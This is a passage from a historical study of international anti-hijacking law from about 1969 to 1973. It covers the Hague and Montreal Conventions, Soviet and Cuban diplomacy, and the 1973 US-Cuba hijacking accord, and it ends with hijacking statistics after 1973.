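On 15 June 1970 Soviet police arrested a group at an airfield near Leningrad who planned to seize a small An-2 aircraft and fly it to Sweden. Nine of the eleven people tried were Jews. In the last week of December the court sentenced two of the defendants, Eduard Kuznetsov and Mark Dymshits, to death. Protests came from abroad, including from the French Communist Party. The Soviet authorities replied that the trial was in keeping with the United Nations resolutions against hijacking, but within days a higher court reduced both death sentences to 15 years in labour camps.

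Then, on 15 October, Pranas Brazinskas and his teenage son Algirdas, both Lithuanians, hijacked a Soviet airliner on a domestic flight from Batumi. They shot dead a nineteen-year-old flight attendant, Nadezhda Kurchenko, wounded other crew members and made the plane land at Trabzon in Turkey. The Soviet Union demanded the hijackers' return. Turkey returned the aircraft and passengers but refused to extradite the two men. It tried and imprisoned them instead, then released them under an amnesty in 1974. In 1976 they reached the United States, which let them stay despite Soviet protests.

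The Soviet Union joined ICAO on 14 November 1970, but it was evidently moving towards the organization before both the Leningrad arrests in June and the killing of Kurchenko in October. A country becomes a member thirty days after it files its papers, so Moscow must have filed them by 15 October, the day Kurchenko was killed. A Soviet delegation had also attended ICAO's special Assembly in Montreal, which opened on 16 June, the day after the arrests, so the decision to send it can hardly have been a reaction to them. The growth of the foreign network of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, was probably one reason for Moscow's move towards ICAO.

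The hijackings do help explain what Soviet diplomats wanted once they were taking part. The Soviet Union did not let most of its citizens leave freely, and some who wanted to leave had begun hijacking aircraft. Turkey's refusal had just shown that Moscow had no legal means of getting the hijackers back.

### The bargain at The Hague

Delegations from 77 states met at The Hague on 1 December 1970. Lloyd Jones writes that the Eastern bloc argued for mandatory extradition, which was close to what the United States had proposed on its own in February 1969. On extradition, the Americans were by then asking only that the aircraft's state of registration have priority if several countries requested the same hijacker.

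The superpowers wanted similar rules for almost opposite reasons, the United States to stop hijackings to a communist country and the Soviet Union to stop hijackings out of one. Poulantzas records that both delegations wanted to emphasize that hijacking was a serious crime whatever its motive, and not a political offence. A strict duty to extradite would have been awkward for the United States, which would have had to send back anyone who hijacked a plane to escape the Soviet Union.

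The conference adopted a duty to extradite or prosecute, rather than mandatory extradition or the American rule of priority. Thirteen West European delegations and Australia's had jointly proposed this compromise. In what appears to have been the vote on this duty, only Tanzania and Algeria opposed it. Thirteen delegations abstained, including Colombia's, which had been the most reliable supporter of the United States the year before.

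The delegations approved the convention as a whole by 74 votes to none. Algeria abstained, mainly because the text took no account of the hijacker's motives. Chile abstained because its government had just changed and its delegates had not had time to get instructions. El Salvador's delegate was ill but said he would have voted in favour.

### What counts as hijacking

The *Convention for the suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft* (1970), usually known as the Hague Convention, defines a crime, which the Tokyo Convention had avoided doing. Under Article 1, a person on board an aircraft in flight commits the offence if he unlawfully seizes or takes control of it by force, threat of force or any other form of intimidation. Attempting to do so, or helping someone else on board to do it, is also an offence.

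The hijacker's motive is irrelevant under the article. A refugee, a revolutionary and an extortionist who do the same thing to a pilot all commit the same offence. Unlike piracy law, the article does not require that the act be committed for "private ends".

The Hague Convention treats an aircraft as in flight from the moment all its outside doors close after boarding until someone opens one to let people off. After a forced landing, the flight legally continues until the authorities take charge. Like the Tokyo Convention, the Hague Convention covers only civil aircraft. It excludes most hijackings that begin and end in the country where the plane is registered, but the duties to arrest, extradite or prosecute still apply if the hijacker is later found abroad.

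The definition has gaps, some of them deliberate. Lloyd Jones points out that a person who bribes or tricks the crew commits no offence under the convention, nor does a crew that diverts its own plane. The convention would therefore not have covered Captain Villamar's flight to Miami in 1958. A person who smuggles a gun on board for someone else and gets off before the doors close is not an accomplice under the convention. The conference rejected an attempt to include accomplices on the ground and left them to the law of the country where they had helped.

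Article 2 requires members to make the offence punishable by "severe penalties" but does not specify how severe. Poulantzas found that national laws provided for about ten years in prison on average and that courts usually imposed between five and seven. At the extremes, an Austrian court gave a man one year for hijacking a Czechoslovak plane to Linz in May 1970, while a man convicted by a jury in Georgia of hijacking an airliner to Havana received a life sentence.

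### Who can try the hijacker

Suppose that countries A and B from the hijacked airliner example have both joined the Hague Convention. The convention applies because the hijacker made A's plane land in B, outside the plane's state of registration.

Article 4 requires the country where a hijacked plane is registered to give itself jurisdiction, along with any country where the plane lands with the suspect still on board. If an airline from another country has leased the plane without a crew, that country must do so too. The delegate of Barbados suggested the rule on leased planes, since the country where such a plane is registered may have little to do with its flights.

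B's courts can now try the hijacker wherever the crime took place, even if the passengers overpowered him over the sea. Greece had faced the old limit on jurisdiction in December 1969, when an Ethiopian airliner landed in Athens with the bodies of two hijackers, their hands tied. A Greek inquiry found that Ethiopian policemen on board had killed them outside Greek airspace, where Greek criminal law did not apply, so the authorities let the plane and the policemen leave. The convention would have given Greece jurisdiction over the hijackers, if they had survived, but not over the men who killed them.

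The hijacker may also escape from B to country D, which has no connection with the flight. Under Article 4(2), D must still have jurisdiction over him if it does not extradite him to one of the countries with a closer link. Delegates added this rule at the conference, and the American representative who signed the convention called the rule one of its most important features. Britain implemented it with its Hijacking Act of 1971, which applies to hijackers of any nationality, wherever the aircraft is and wherever it is registered.

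The convention does not require C, the hijacker's own country, to establish jurisdiction based on his citizenship. But C may still try him if its law allows, because the convention does not exclude existing national jurisdiction.

### What B has to do with him

B's first duties are much the same as under the Tokyo Convention. It must release the passengers and the plane, detain the hijacker if the circumstances warrant, and report to A and C.

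A now asks B to extradite the hijacker. Article 8 removes several obstacles A would have faced before. It adds hijacking to the extraditable crimes in every existing extradition treaty between members and obliges them to include it in future ones. Like the Tokyo Convention, it also has B treat the crime, for extradition purposes, as if it had taken place in A. If B's law requires an extradition treaty and the two countries have none, B may use the convention instead.

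Because that last rule uses the word "may", B can decline to use the convention, and the other conditions in B's own extradition law still apply. These are likely to include the political-offence exception, which the convention does not mention. B can therefore refuse A's request even if it is properly made.

Article 7 then requires B, if it does not extradite the hijacker, to submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever" and whether or not the crime took place on its territory. The prosecutors must decide as they would for an ordinary serious crime under B's law. Members must also give one another as much help as they can with the proceedings, which may matter a good deal when nearly all the witnesses are in A.

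### Why a weaker duty was easier to accept

Article 7 obliges B's government to give the hijacker's case to its prosecutors, but it does not require B to try or punish him. The prosecutors might decide that the evidence is too weak, and it may be if A refuses to send its witnesses to a country it has no relations with. A treaty that required punishment would be hard to write, because a government with independent courts cannot promise that they will convict.

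The words about ordinary serious crimes limit what the prosecutors can decide in good faith. If they would normally charge a man who held eighty people at gunpoint, they should charge this hijacker, even if they admire his politics. Lloyd Jones therefore expected prosecutions in the vast majority of cases. But nobody outside B checks how the prosecutors reached their decision. Even if they prosecute, the judge may be lenient, and the convention does not prevent B from letting the hijacker stay after he has served his sentence.

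The American delegation considered this stronger than what ICAO's lawyers had drafted. Their draft called for submitting a case for a decision on whether to prosecute, while the final text calls for submitting it "for the purpose of prosecution". Volpe and Stewart describe the result as removing the safe haven. That is fair only if "safe haven" means a place where a hijacker would escape the law altogether, because he could still choose the country whose prosecutors and judges were most likely to sympathize with him.

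Governments could accept the duty because it was weak. West European governments did not want to send people back to communist countries, but by 1970 they were already putting some hijackers on trial. Besides the Austrian case, a West German court gave a Czechoslovak couple two and a half years and 18 months for forcing a plane to Munich, and a Danish court gave a Pole six years for hijacking one to Copenhagen. Article 7 required little more than these governments were already doing. They could condemn the act without sending the hijacker to a Czechoslovak or Polish prison, and they could let him stay afterwards.

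Even allies were not always willing to extradite hijackers to each other. In October 1969 Raffaele Minichiello, a twenty-year-old US Marine, hijacked a TWA airliner from the United States to Rome. Italy refused to return him, mainly for what Poulantzas calls sentimental reasons, and its courts sentenced him to seven and a half years. If Italy refused an ally, it was unrealistic to expect West Germany to send Czech hijackers back to Prague.

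The treaty does not mention asylum, so Latin American states could keep their tradition of granting it. The United States gave up guaranteed return of hijackers, but it also avoided promising to send Cubans back to Castro. The Soviet Union got less than it wanted, since a hijacker who reached the West might serve only a year or two. Still, Western governments had agreed to treat him as a criminal suspect even if he had been fleeing communism, which was more than they had conceded in the 1940s. Because few people hijacked planes to the Soviet Union, the treaty placed very little burden on Moscow.

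### Signatures, ratifications and disputes

The official record, the United Nations' *Convention for the suppression of unlawful seizure of aircraft* (1970), shows fifty signatures on 16 December 1970, the last day of the conference. The signatories included the United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and South Africa. The Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine signed separately because they had their own seats at the United Nations. Algeria, Lebanon, Libya and Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) took part in the conference but did not sign. Cuba refused to join.

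A treaty normally has a *depositary*, a government or organization that keeps the original text and receives the documents by which countries join. This treaty has three, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and a country can join through any of them. This was useful during the Cold War because some governments did not recognize each other. East Germany signed and ratified only in Moscow, so the United States and Britain did not have to accept documents from a state they did not recognize. The government in Taiwan, which the Soviet Union did not recognize, ratified in Washington.

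The Hague Convention was to enter into force thirty days after its tenth ratification. It did so on 14 October 1971, ten months after the signing, whereas the Tokyo Convention had taken more than six years. Japan ratified first, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Israel were also early members. The United States ratified on 14 September 1971 and the Soviet Union ten days later. By the early 1980s the convention had 100 members.

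Countries accepted the Hague Convention quickly partly because it let them avoid being taken to court. Suppose country A believes that country B's prosecutors dropped a hijacking case out of political sympathy. Under Article 12, the two governments should first negotiate. If that fails, either can demand arbitration, and if they cannot agree within six months on how to organize it, either can go to the International Court of Justice. But a country can declare, when it signs or joins, that it does not accept this procedure. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine and Mongolia all did so, as did Chile, Guatemala and Ecuador.

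Such a reservation works in both directions, so neither Washington nor Moscow could take the other before the court over a hijacker. The convention does require members to report to ICAO's Council on what they did with each hijacker, including the outcome of any trial, which makes inaction harder to hide. The convention did not include an American plan to cut off air services to countries that protected hijackers.

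### Bombs and the Montreal Convention

The Hague Convention covers only people who are on board. In February 1970 bombs exploded on two European airliners within hours of each other, and whoever planted them did not need to be on board. A Swissair plane bound for Tel Aviv crashed, killing all 47 people on it. An Austrian Airlines plane was damaged but landed safely at Frankfurt.

Eleven European governments responded by calling for a special ICAO Assembly, which met in Montreal in June 1970. Volpe and Stewart report that 91 of ICAO's 119 members attended. The Assembly recommended airport security measures and asked for a separate treaty on sabotage. ICAO's Legal Committee drafted the treaty in London that autumn, and a diplomatic conference in Montreal completed it the following year. Governments signed the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Civil Aviation,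 usually known as the Montreal Convention, on 23 September 1971.

It makes five kinds of act an offence when a person commits them unlawfully and intentionally:

- violence against someone on board an aircraft in flight, if it is likely to endanger the aircraft
- destroying an aircraft in service, or damaging it so that it cannot fly or is unsafe in flight
- placing a bomb or other dangerous device or substance on an aircraft in service
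- destroying, damaging or interfering with air navigation facilities, if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight
- passing on information known to be false and thereby endangering an aircraft in flight

Attempts and accomplices are covered too, and the accomplice need not be on the plane.

The term *in service* is wider than "in flight". It covers an aircraft from when ground staff or crew begin to prepare it for a particular flight until 24 hours after it lands. A saboteur is likely to act during this time, while the doors are open and people are loading baggage, refuelling or cleaning the cabin.

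The new offences also fill a gap that Lloyd Jones finds in the Hague Convention. A person might hide explosives on a plane, stay on the ground, and threaten by radio to set them off unless the pilot changes course. He controls the aircraft as effectively as an armed man in the cockpit, but he is not a hijacker under the Hague Convention because he is not on board. Under the Montreal Convention, he commits an offence as soon as he plants the explosives.

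The Montreal Convention mostly copies the Hague Convention's rules for dealing with offenders. If a mechanic in country A puts a bomb on an airliner and then flees to country B, B must extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, without exception. The penalties must be severe, the political-offence exception to extradition remains, and a country can opt out of the procedure for settling disputes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain are again the depositaries. The convention also needed ten ratifications and entered into force on 26 January 1973.

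## How the United States and Cuba reached an accord, 1969 to 1973

Most people who hijacked American planes went to Cuba, and Cuba refused to join the Hague Convention. So while American diplomats worked on a global treaty, they also sought a separate agreement with Cuba, which took a little over four years to reach.

On 6 February 1969, two weeks after becoming Secretary of State, William Rogers wrote to President Nixon about hijacking. Since New Year, hijackers had taken nine American airliners and three foreign ones to Cuba. Rogers wrote that no hijacking had yet caused a serious international problem, and that the Cubans had been "meticulous" about returning planes and passengers fairly promptly. He worried about a fatal accident, or a hijacking to a less cooperative country, such as North Korea. Kissinger forwarded the paper the next day with his own comments (Kissinger, 1969, *Memorandum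 from the President’s Assistant For National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*).

The Johnson administration had already approached Cuba twice through the Swiss embassy in Havana. An airlift was bringing Cuban refugees to the United States, and its planes flew back to Cuba empty. In July 1968 the administration suggested using the return flights to carry Cubans who wanted to go home, so that they would not need to hijack a plane. Rogers expected the benefit to be mainly psychological, because most of the hijackers were American citizens. In December the administration proposed that each country return people who hijacked the other's commercial aircraft.

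Cuba answered both approaches on 1 February 1969. It would accept a limited number of returning Cubans, since a large number would need houses and jobs, but it would not accept anyone who had left illegally. It later let some return through Mexico. Cuba would also let passengers fly home on the hijacked plane if the crew, the airline and the American authorities took responsibility for their safety. Until then, only the crew could leave on that plane, while the passengers waited, usually overnight, for a chartered plane from Miami. The two governments soon made this change.

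Cuba said it could not make a bilateral commitment about the hijackers themselves "under present circumstances", though it might take measures "on its own account" if hijackings continued at the same rate. Castro told the Swiss ambassador that he was concerned too, "especially since most of the hijackers are not completely normal people". He added that many of the Cubans among them had earlier fled the island illegally, especially through the American naval base at Guantánamo. Kissinger noted that Castro had recently hinted that Cuba might return hijackers if the United States stopped Cubans from leaving through the base.

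Kissinger also warned Nixon that the Cuban offer of 1961, which Washington had left unanswered, might be embarrassing. Within four days, on 11 February, Stars and Stripes (1969), the newspaper of the American armed forces, reported the offer and dated the Cuban note 11 August 1961.

Rogers also tried other intermediaries. At American request, the head of the airlines' international association raised hijacking in Havana in January, without result. Washington also asked Canada, Mexico and the president of ICAO to speak to the Cubans, though Mexico had already failed to get its own hijackers back. The State Department considered sending James Donovan, the lawyer who had negotiated the release of the Bay of Pigs prisoners, but set the idea aside after the Cuban reply.

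### Law 1226

Cuba did act on its own. On 16 September 1969, President Osvaldo Dorticós, Castro and the foreign minister, Raúl Roa, signed Law 1226, which the government published three days later.

In a long preamble, the Cuban government accused the United States and its Latin American "lackeys" of encouraging people to seize Cuban planes and boats, and of welcoming common murderers as heroes. It conceded that a few of the hijackers who came to Cuba had been in real danger because of their politics. It described the others as common criminals, mentally unbalanced people, and people who wanted to live in another country for personal reasons, and did not count any of them as revolutionaries.

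The law covers much more than hijacking. Article 1 applies to anyone who seizes or steals an aircraft or vessel by any means, or who diverts one by violence, intimidation, deceit, bribery or collusion with the crew. It also applies to anyone who enters or leaves a country in breach of its migration, customs or disease-control rules. The law therefore covered a Cuban who climbed the fence at Guantánamo as well as an American who hijacked a plane at gunpoint.

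Under Article 2, Cuba "may" return an offender to the affected country at that country's request. Article 3 limits this to countries that have agreed bilaterally with Cuba to apply the same policy, on a basis of equality and strict reciprocity. Article 4 lets Cuba deal with its own nationals itself. Article 5 lets Cuba give asylum to people who come for political reasons and had to use this extreme method to escape a real danger of death or grave repression. Cuban immigration officials were to decide each request for a hijacker's return by a summary procedure.

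Viron Vaky, who handled Latin America on the National Security Council staff, thought Cuba had conceded little with the law. In *Memorandum From Viron P. Vaky of the National Security Council Staff*, he pointed out to Kissinger that Cuba would still decide whom to extradite, whatever agreements it made with other governments. But he thought Cuba's public disapproval might discourage some potential hijackers.

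Vaky suggested two likely motives. Cuba was under growing international criticism for receiving hijackers, and it wanted to weaken the diplomatic isolation that the Organization of American States (OAS) had imposed on it. Under the law, any country that wanted its hijackers back had to negotiate with Cuba. He suspected the law might also be a direct approach to Washington, because a senior Cuban official, Carlos Rafael Rodríguez, had just told an American reporter that it was an opportunity for better relations. Guevara had suggested something similar to Goodwin in 1961.

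### Reciprocity and asylum

In November Nixon authorized Rogers to accept the Cuban invitation. The United States offered, through the Swiss, to return people who diverted Cuban ships and planes by force or the threat of force. It made the offer "on the basis of equality and reciprocity," as Law 1226 specified. But Rogers told Nixon he expected most hijackers from Cuba to be entitled to political asylum.

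The offer was therefore reciprocal on paper, but in practice Cuba would have returned American hijackers, few of whom had a good claim to asylum, while the United States kept nearly all the Cubans. Nixon did not want to antagonize Cuban exiles by agreeing to send hijackers back to Castro, according to OnCuba News' *Stolen flights hands up again*, which relies on declassified documents cited by the historian Peter Kornbluh.

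This did not fit well with what Washington was telling other governments. At ICAO the United States was asking them to give up asylum for hijackers altogether, and Rogers had accepted in February that it might then have to return someone fleeing persecution. On 18 September Nixon told the UN General Assembly that "sky piracy cannot be ended as long as the pirates receive asylum." Yet his administration wanted to keep asylum with Cuba, the country to which this rule would have mattered most.

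Cuba had also kept asylum in its own law, so it could hardly object to the principle. But the two governments would have applied it very differently. Cuba saw the people who seized planes and boats to reach Florida as criminals, and some of them had killed, but the United States saw most of them as refugees. Cuba also wanted an agreement to cover the other offences in Law 1226, especially illegal emigration, which the United States did not want to punish.

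Cuba replied that it was "disposed to work out an agreement" with Law 1226 as the legal basis. Castro then said in a speech on 22 April 1970 that governments wanting an agreement must accept the law "article by article without removing a single comma". He also hinted that the United States should stop letting Cubans leave through Guantánamo. Rogers told Nixon to reject any such condition. The Americans would have had to hold the refugees at the base or hand them back, and he thought that openly discouraging Cubans from entering the base could amount to building a "Berlin Wall".

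Rogers nonetheless recommended sending Cuba a draft agreement. Kissinger supported him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, and Nixon approved the proposal on 11 June. Under the short draft, each government would return hijackers of planes and ships on request, but could keep its own nationals and anyone to whom it gave asylum. Law 1226 also contained both exceptions, but the draft left out the law's provisions on illegal emigration.

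Neither Rogers nor Kissinger expected much from it. Rogers thought it worth pursuing while there was any hope of stopping hijackings, and he also did not want Castro to be able to say that Washington had failed to answer him. Kissinger wrote that if Castro backed away, the United States could accuse him of insincerity.

The Swiss embassy delivered the draft on 11 July, and Roa replied on 29 September in a note that *Memorandum from Arnold Nachmanoff of the National Security Council Staff* reproduces in full. Roa wrote that Cuba was willing to sign "immediately" on the basis of Law 1226, but would not accept or respect any international hijacking agreement that omitted any of the law's offences. He hoped that the Americans wanted an agreement and were not making "a mere move for psychological effect".

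The Swiss ambassador, Alfred Fischli, repeatedly asked Roa what Cuba would like to change in the American draft. Roa said only that Washington need not accept the preamble, which was some concession given its contents. Fischli concluded that the Cubans were stalling and did not want other countries to blame them for the delay.

The Americans had an answer ready in October, but held it back when hijackers took a Costa Rican airliner to Cuba. Castro was apparently angry about remarks by Costa Rica's president, and Cuba kept the plane longer than usual and charged too much for alleged repairs. Some weeks later, Nachmanoff asked Kissinger to approve the answer in order to keep the Cubans under pressure and not let them hold the initiative with "hollow declarations". He did not claim that they had become readier to agree. Each government thus suspected, with some reason, that the other was writing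 to impress outsiders.

### Why Cuba stayed out of the Hague Convention

The Hague conference met that December, but Cuba did not join the resulting convention until after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Dorticós objected on political grounds. He said ratification would not prevent hijacking because its roots lay in "tyranny in the United States", by which he meant the killing of Black Americans and the war in Vietnam. This may have explained why Americans hijacked planes, but it did not explain why Cuba should not promise to prosecute hijackers, given that Castro himself was worried about them.

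Major Claudio Rey Moriña led the Cuban delegation to ICAO's Assembly in Montreal in 1970. There he accused the United States of organizing and financing the hijacking of Cuban planes and boats well before any other country suffered from it. He said that the only feasible remedy was bilateral agreements based on equality and reciprocity. Law 1226 had already ruled out accepting decisions by the OAS, which Cuba regarded as an accomplice in the American blockade, or by the UN, which had stood by while Cuba was losing its planes.

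A bilateral agreement also offered Cuba more than the Hague Convention did. The Convention does not cover stolen boats, illegal emigration or armed raids by exiles, which Havana most wanted to stop. It would have let the United States keep every Cuban hijacker, as long as American prosecutors considered his case. And to get a bilateral agreement, Washington would have to negotiate with Cuba on equal terms while asking the rest of the hemisphere to have nothing to do with Castro.

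### The limits of a messenger

Switzerland's instructions to its ambassador did not make an agreement easier. In June 1971 Silvio Masnata, the new Swiss ambassador in Havana, thought an American note about hijacking would irritate the Cubans, and he wanted to advise the Americans on its tone. His superiors in Bern reminded him that a protecting power does not tell the country it represents what attitude to take. They told him not to intervene unless the Americans made his work impossible.

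Masnata objected in a letter later printed in the Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (Masnata, 2014, *Intérêts américains*). He thought that even an honest broker should warn his client of danger, as you would shout to a man about to step into an open manhole, and that the client could then ignore the warning. He accepted that the Americans did not want better relations with Cuba, but they did want an agreement on hijacking, and they wanted Cuba to keep helping when American planes and boats strayed into its territory.

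The argument was reasonable, but so was Bern's caution, since the Cubans would have had less use for a Swiss ambassador who seemed to be working on American policy. In any case, a better-worded note could not have settled who would get asylum, and the negotiations made no visible progress for another year.

### The Southern Airways hijacking

From 1971, more hijackers demanded money. On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways DC-9 that had left Birmingham, Alabama, with 31 passengers and crew. They demanded $10 million. When the airline produced only $2 million, they threatened to crash the plane into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They also shot and wounded the co-pilot. The flight ended in Havana, where the Cubans promptly arrested the three men. Cuba returned the ransom to the airline.

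Rogers had warned in 1969 that a hijacking might end in an accident. This hijacking could have killed everyone on board and people on the ground. Newspapers demanded an agreement with Cuba, and the administration found it harder to treat the talks mainly as a way to show that Castro was insincere.

Cuba had reasons to be alarmed too. The hijackers had no interest in its revolution and had apparently chosen Cuba because it had no working arrangement for sending them back. A plane crash on the way to Havana would have damaged the country's reputation. Castro was by then trying to repair relations with other Latin American governments, whose planes hijackers were also taking to Cuba, and being known as the host of armed extortionists made this harder. Within days, Radio Havana announced that the government was ready to take steps towards "a broad agreement" with the United States.

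Charlie Hill, an American hijacker who has lived in Cuba since 1971, told OnCuba News that the threat to the nuclear plant made Washington prepare to sign. The timing supports his account, since the first meeting took place fifteen days after the hijacking. But the two governments moved so quickly partly because they had been exchanging notes for nearly four years. Each already knew what the other wanted, and Cuba had a law on which to base a draft.

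### Twelve weeks of talks

Rogers sent his answer to Havana through the Swiss ambassador in Washington, Felix Schnyder. Hurwitch recorded their conversation in *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder*, which was ready on 17 November. Rogers told Schnyder that American policy toward Cuba had not changed and that an agreement on hijacking was a separate matter. Castro wanted to negotiate through the Swiss. Rogers agreed and said the United States was not considering direct talks, although he wondered whether the Swiss could arrange a faster procedure.

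Masnata therefore negotiated in Havana with no Americans present. At the first meeting, on 25 November, the Cubans presented a draft agreement, and the Americans responded with a counter-proposal. On 20 December the vice foreign minister, Anillo Capote, invited Masnata to an informal meeting and told him that Cuban lawyers were still studying the counter-proposal. According to Masnata's report, which Meyer passed to Rogers in *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Meyer)*, Cuba had not decided whether a government should be able to choose between returning a hijacker and trying him. Masnata thought it too early even to mention extradition procedure or the 1904 extradition treaty between the United States and Cuba.

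Masnata did make two other points on behalf of the Americans. First, the counter-proposal set no minimum penalty because American law did so for only a few offences, not because Washington took the crimes lightly. Second, the United States had to take account of its own laws but would not ask Cuba to change any of its own. The second point visibly caught Vice Minister Anillo's attention, perhaps because Castro had said that he would not remove a comma from Law 1226. Masnata found Anillo serious and courteous and saw no reason to doubt his good faith. He could not tell whether the lawyers were really causing the delay or whether everyone was waiting for Castro to return from Moscow.

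By 13 February 1973 the two sides had an agreed text. Vallimarescu told the White House that earlier attempts had failed because Cuba wanted the United States to return illegal exiles, including those already living there, and to prohibit attacks on Cuba by émigré groups. The new text dealt with both concerns but applied only to future acts, so exiles already in the United States would not have to be returned.

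The United States and Cuba had no embassies in each other's capitals, so on 15 February they concluded the accord by exchanging four notes through intermediaries. The United Nations Treaty Series prints the notes together. In Washington, Rogers sent the text to Jaroslav Zantovsky, the Czechoslovak chargé d'affaires, who accepted it for Cuba. In Havana, Roa sent the same text to Masnata, who accepted it for the United States. The accord took effect that day.

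### What the accord required

The 1973 accord has four articles and some final provisions, all "on the bases of equality and strict reciprocity". Cuba had insisted on this formula since 1969 and later used it with other countries. Its July 1974 convention with Colombia, reproduced in the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 51 de 1977* (1977), begins in much the same way.

The first article applies to anyone who "seizes, removes, appropriates or diverts" an aircraft or vessel registered in one country and brings it to the other. The country where he arrives must either return him for trial or try him itself for the applicable offence that carries the most severe penalty. If the act is not a crime under its law, it must return him, unless the offence was minor.

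This rule is stricter than the Hague Convention, which only requires a government to submit the case to its prosecutors. It is also broader, because it applies even without force or intimidation. It would have covered Captain Villamar's flight to Miami and anyone who quietly took a boat from a Cuban harbour.

The choice between return and trial avoided the problem that had blocked the earlier drafts. Washington did not have to send a Cuban hijacker back to Castro, but it had to put him on trial if it kept him. Vallimarescu told the White House that the parties would give "serious consideration" to extradition, but the text states no such preference and lets the country holding the hijacker choose either course.

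The same article requires each government to let the innocent passengers and crew continue their journey without delay, and to protect and return the plane or vessel, its cargo and any money obtained by extortion. It mentions extorted funds twice. Extortion had not been an issue in 1961, but it was after the Southern Airways hijacking. Most of the article was more useful to the United States, because far more hijackers were going south than north. Cuba benefited because the article also covered boats.

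The second article was included for Cuba's benefit. It required each country to put on trial, "with a view to severe punishment", anyone on its territory who planned, promoted, directed or joined a violent expedition against the other country, or against aircraft or vessels travelling to or from it. The article applied wherever the expedition started, so exiles in Miami could not avoid it by launching their boats from another island. Cuba had the same obligation, but there were no armed groups of American exiles in Cuba planning raids on Florida.

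Cuba also wanted the third article, under which each government must strictly apply its own laws to citizens of the other who arrive in breach of rules on immigration, health or customs. Cuba had originally demanded the return of people who left illegally, and this article was what remained of that demand. It was a much smaller concession for the United States, because Congress could still decide how generous American immigration law should be to Cubans.

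Washington's concern about asylum appears in the fourth article, although the word itself does not. A government may take "extenuating or mitigating circumstances" into account if the hijacker meets all of these conditions:

- the authorities were seeking him for strictly political reasons
- he was in real and imminent danger of death
- he had no viable alternative way of leaving the country
- nobody extorted money or physically injured anyone in connection with the hijacking

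Few people could meet these conditions. A Cuban who faced ten years in prison for his opinions would not qualify, because the exception covered only people in danger of death. The nine hijackers who received American asylum after the murder of a Cuban guard would not have qualified either. Cuba's own Law 1226 had allowed asylum for people fleeing "grave repression" as well as death, so the accord's exception was narrower. It is also unclear what a hijacker would gain by meeting the conditions. Vallimarescu described the article as an exemption for cases of political asylum, but mitigating circumstances normally reduce a sentence and do not prevent a trial. This vagueness probably made the article easier for both governments to accept.

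The word "hereafter" limited the first two articles to future acts, so the United States did not have to act against exiles for what they had already done, and Cuba did not have to do anything about the hijackers already living there. The accord therefore did not cover the Southern Airways hijackers, whose hijacking had helped to bring it about.

The accord was to last five years, and the two governments could renew it for another five by express decision. Either could end it earlier by giving six months' written notice. Cuba gave notice in October 1976, and the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* called the decision "unjustified and arbitrary". The accord provided for no court or arbitrator. If one government thought the other was letting hijackers or raiders go, it could complain through the Swiss or the Czechoslovaks, and if that failed,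 it could end the accord.

### An agreement about hijacking and nothing else

Nixon worried mainly that the accord might look like a reconciliation. He asked Rogers whether it would "get into anything in terms of normalization of relations", and said that was the only thing that would concern him. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 43-66* (1973), the log of their telephone call on 13 February, also lists the topic, along with extradition, Southern Airways and Rogers's coming press conference.

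That afternoon Nixon discussed the announcement with his press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, and General Alexander Haig. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (1973) lists normalization again, followed by vessels, small boats and the Cuban-American community. The log does not record what they said, but the difficulty was probably that Cubans had been fleeing to Florida in small boats for years, and their relatives there would want to know whether the government now meant to prosecute them.

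Rogers told reporters that the agreement "does not foreshadow a change of policies". He then had American ambassadors deliver the same assurance across Latin America. *Circular telegram 43380 From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Posts* contains his letter to foreign ministers, which promised that the United States still firmly supported the OAS sanctions on Cuba and would not change its position without consulting them. The ministers appreciated the letter, but their reactions suggested that support for the sanctions was weakening. Jamaica, Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, and Guyana had already established relations with Havana.

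Cuba also kept the accord narrow. Castro had asked for the Swiss to conduct the talks, and the final text does not mention the trade embargo, expropriated American property or the base at Guantánamo. Cuba had once demanded that the Americans accept Law 1226 exactly as written, but it settled for parts of it.

The two governments arguably missed a chance for a wider thaw. In 1961 Guevara had offered talks on hijacking as a way into larger subjects, and Washington turned him down. In 1969 Rogers hinted to the Swiss ambassador that an agreement on hijacking might help to ease tensions, but the Cubans did not sign the American draft that followed. Each side offered the prospect of better relations when it was the one that most wanted hijackers back. By 1973 both wanted an agreement, but Nixon would not consider anything beyond that, even though the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, and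 the Republican senator George Aiken had suggested that talks could help to restore diplomatic ties.

The argument is stronger for 1961 than for 1973. In 1961, nobody in Washington tested whether Guevara meant the concessions he had listed. Cuba made no comparable offer in the winter of 1972 to 1973, and Nixon would probably have rejected the accord if it had come with one. The talks did give the two governments some practice in dealing with each other through intermediaries, which the Carter administration later found useful when it sought modestly better relations.

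## What the agreements achieved and where they failed, after 1973

Hijackings of American airliners almost stopped in the year the accord took effect. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), Landes counts 124 attempts between 1968 and 1972 and one in 1973. Attempts fell less steeply in the rest of the world. The table gives his totals and yearly averages calculated from them.

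| Period | American airliners | Per year | Other countries | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 to 1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968 to 1972 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973 to September 1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 14.9 |

Landes leaves out small private planes. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, include them and sort flights by where they took off. They count 20 hijacking attempts on flights from American airports in 1968, 39 in 1969 and two in 1973. On flights from other countries, they count 15 in 1968, a peak of 64 in 1970 and a low of 14 in 1975.

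The improvement was not permanent, though the United States never again had as many hijacking attempts in a year as in 1969. Flights from American airports had 20 attempts in 1980 and 21 in 1983, then none from 1992 to 1999. Elsewhere, the number rose to 28 in 1977, 34 in 1985 and 39 in 1990.

### Screening and the accord in the same six weeks

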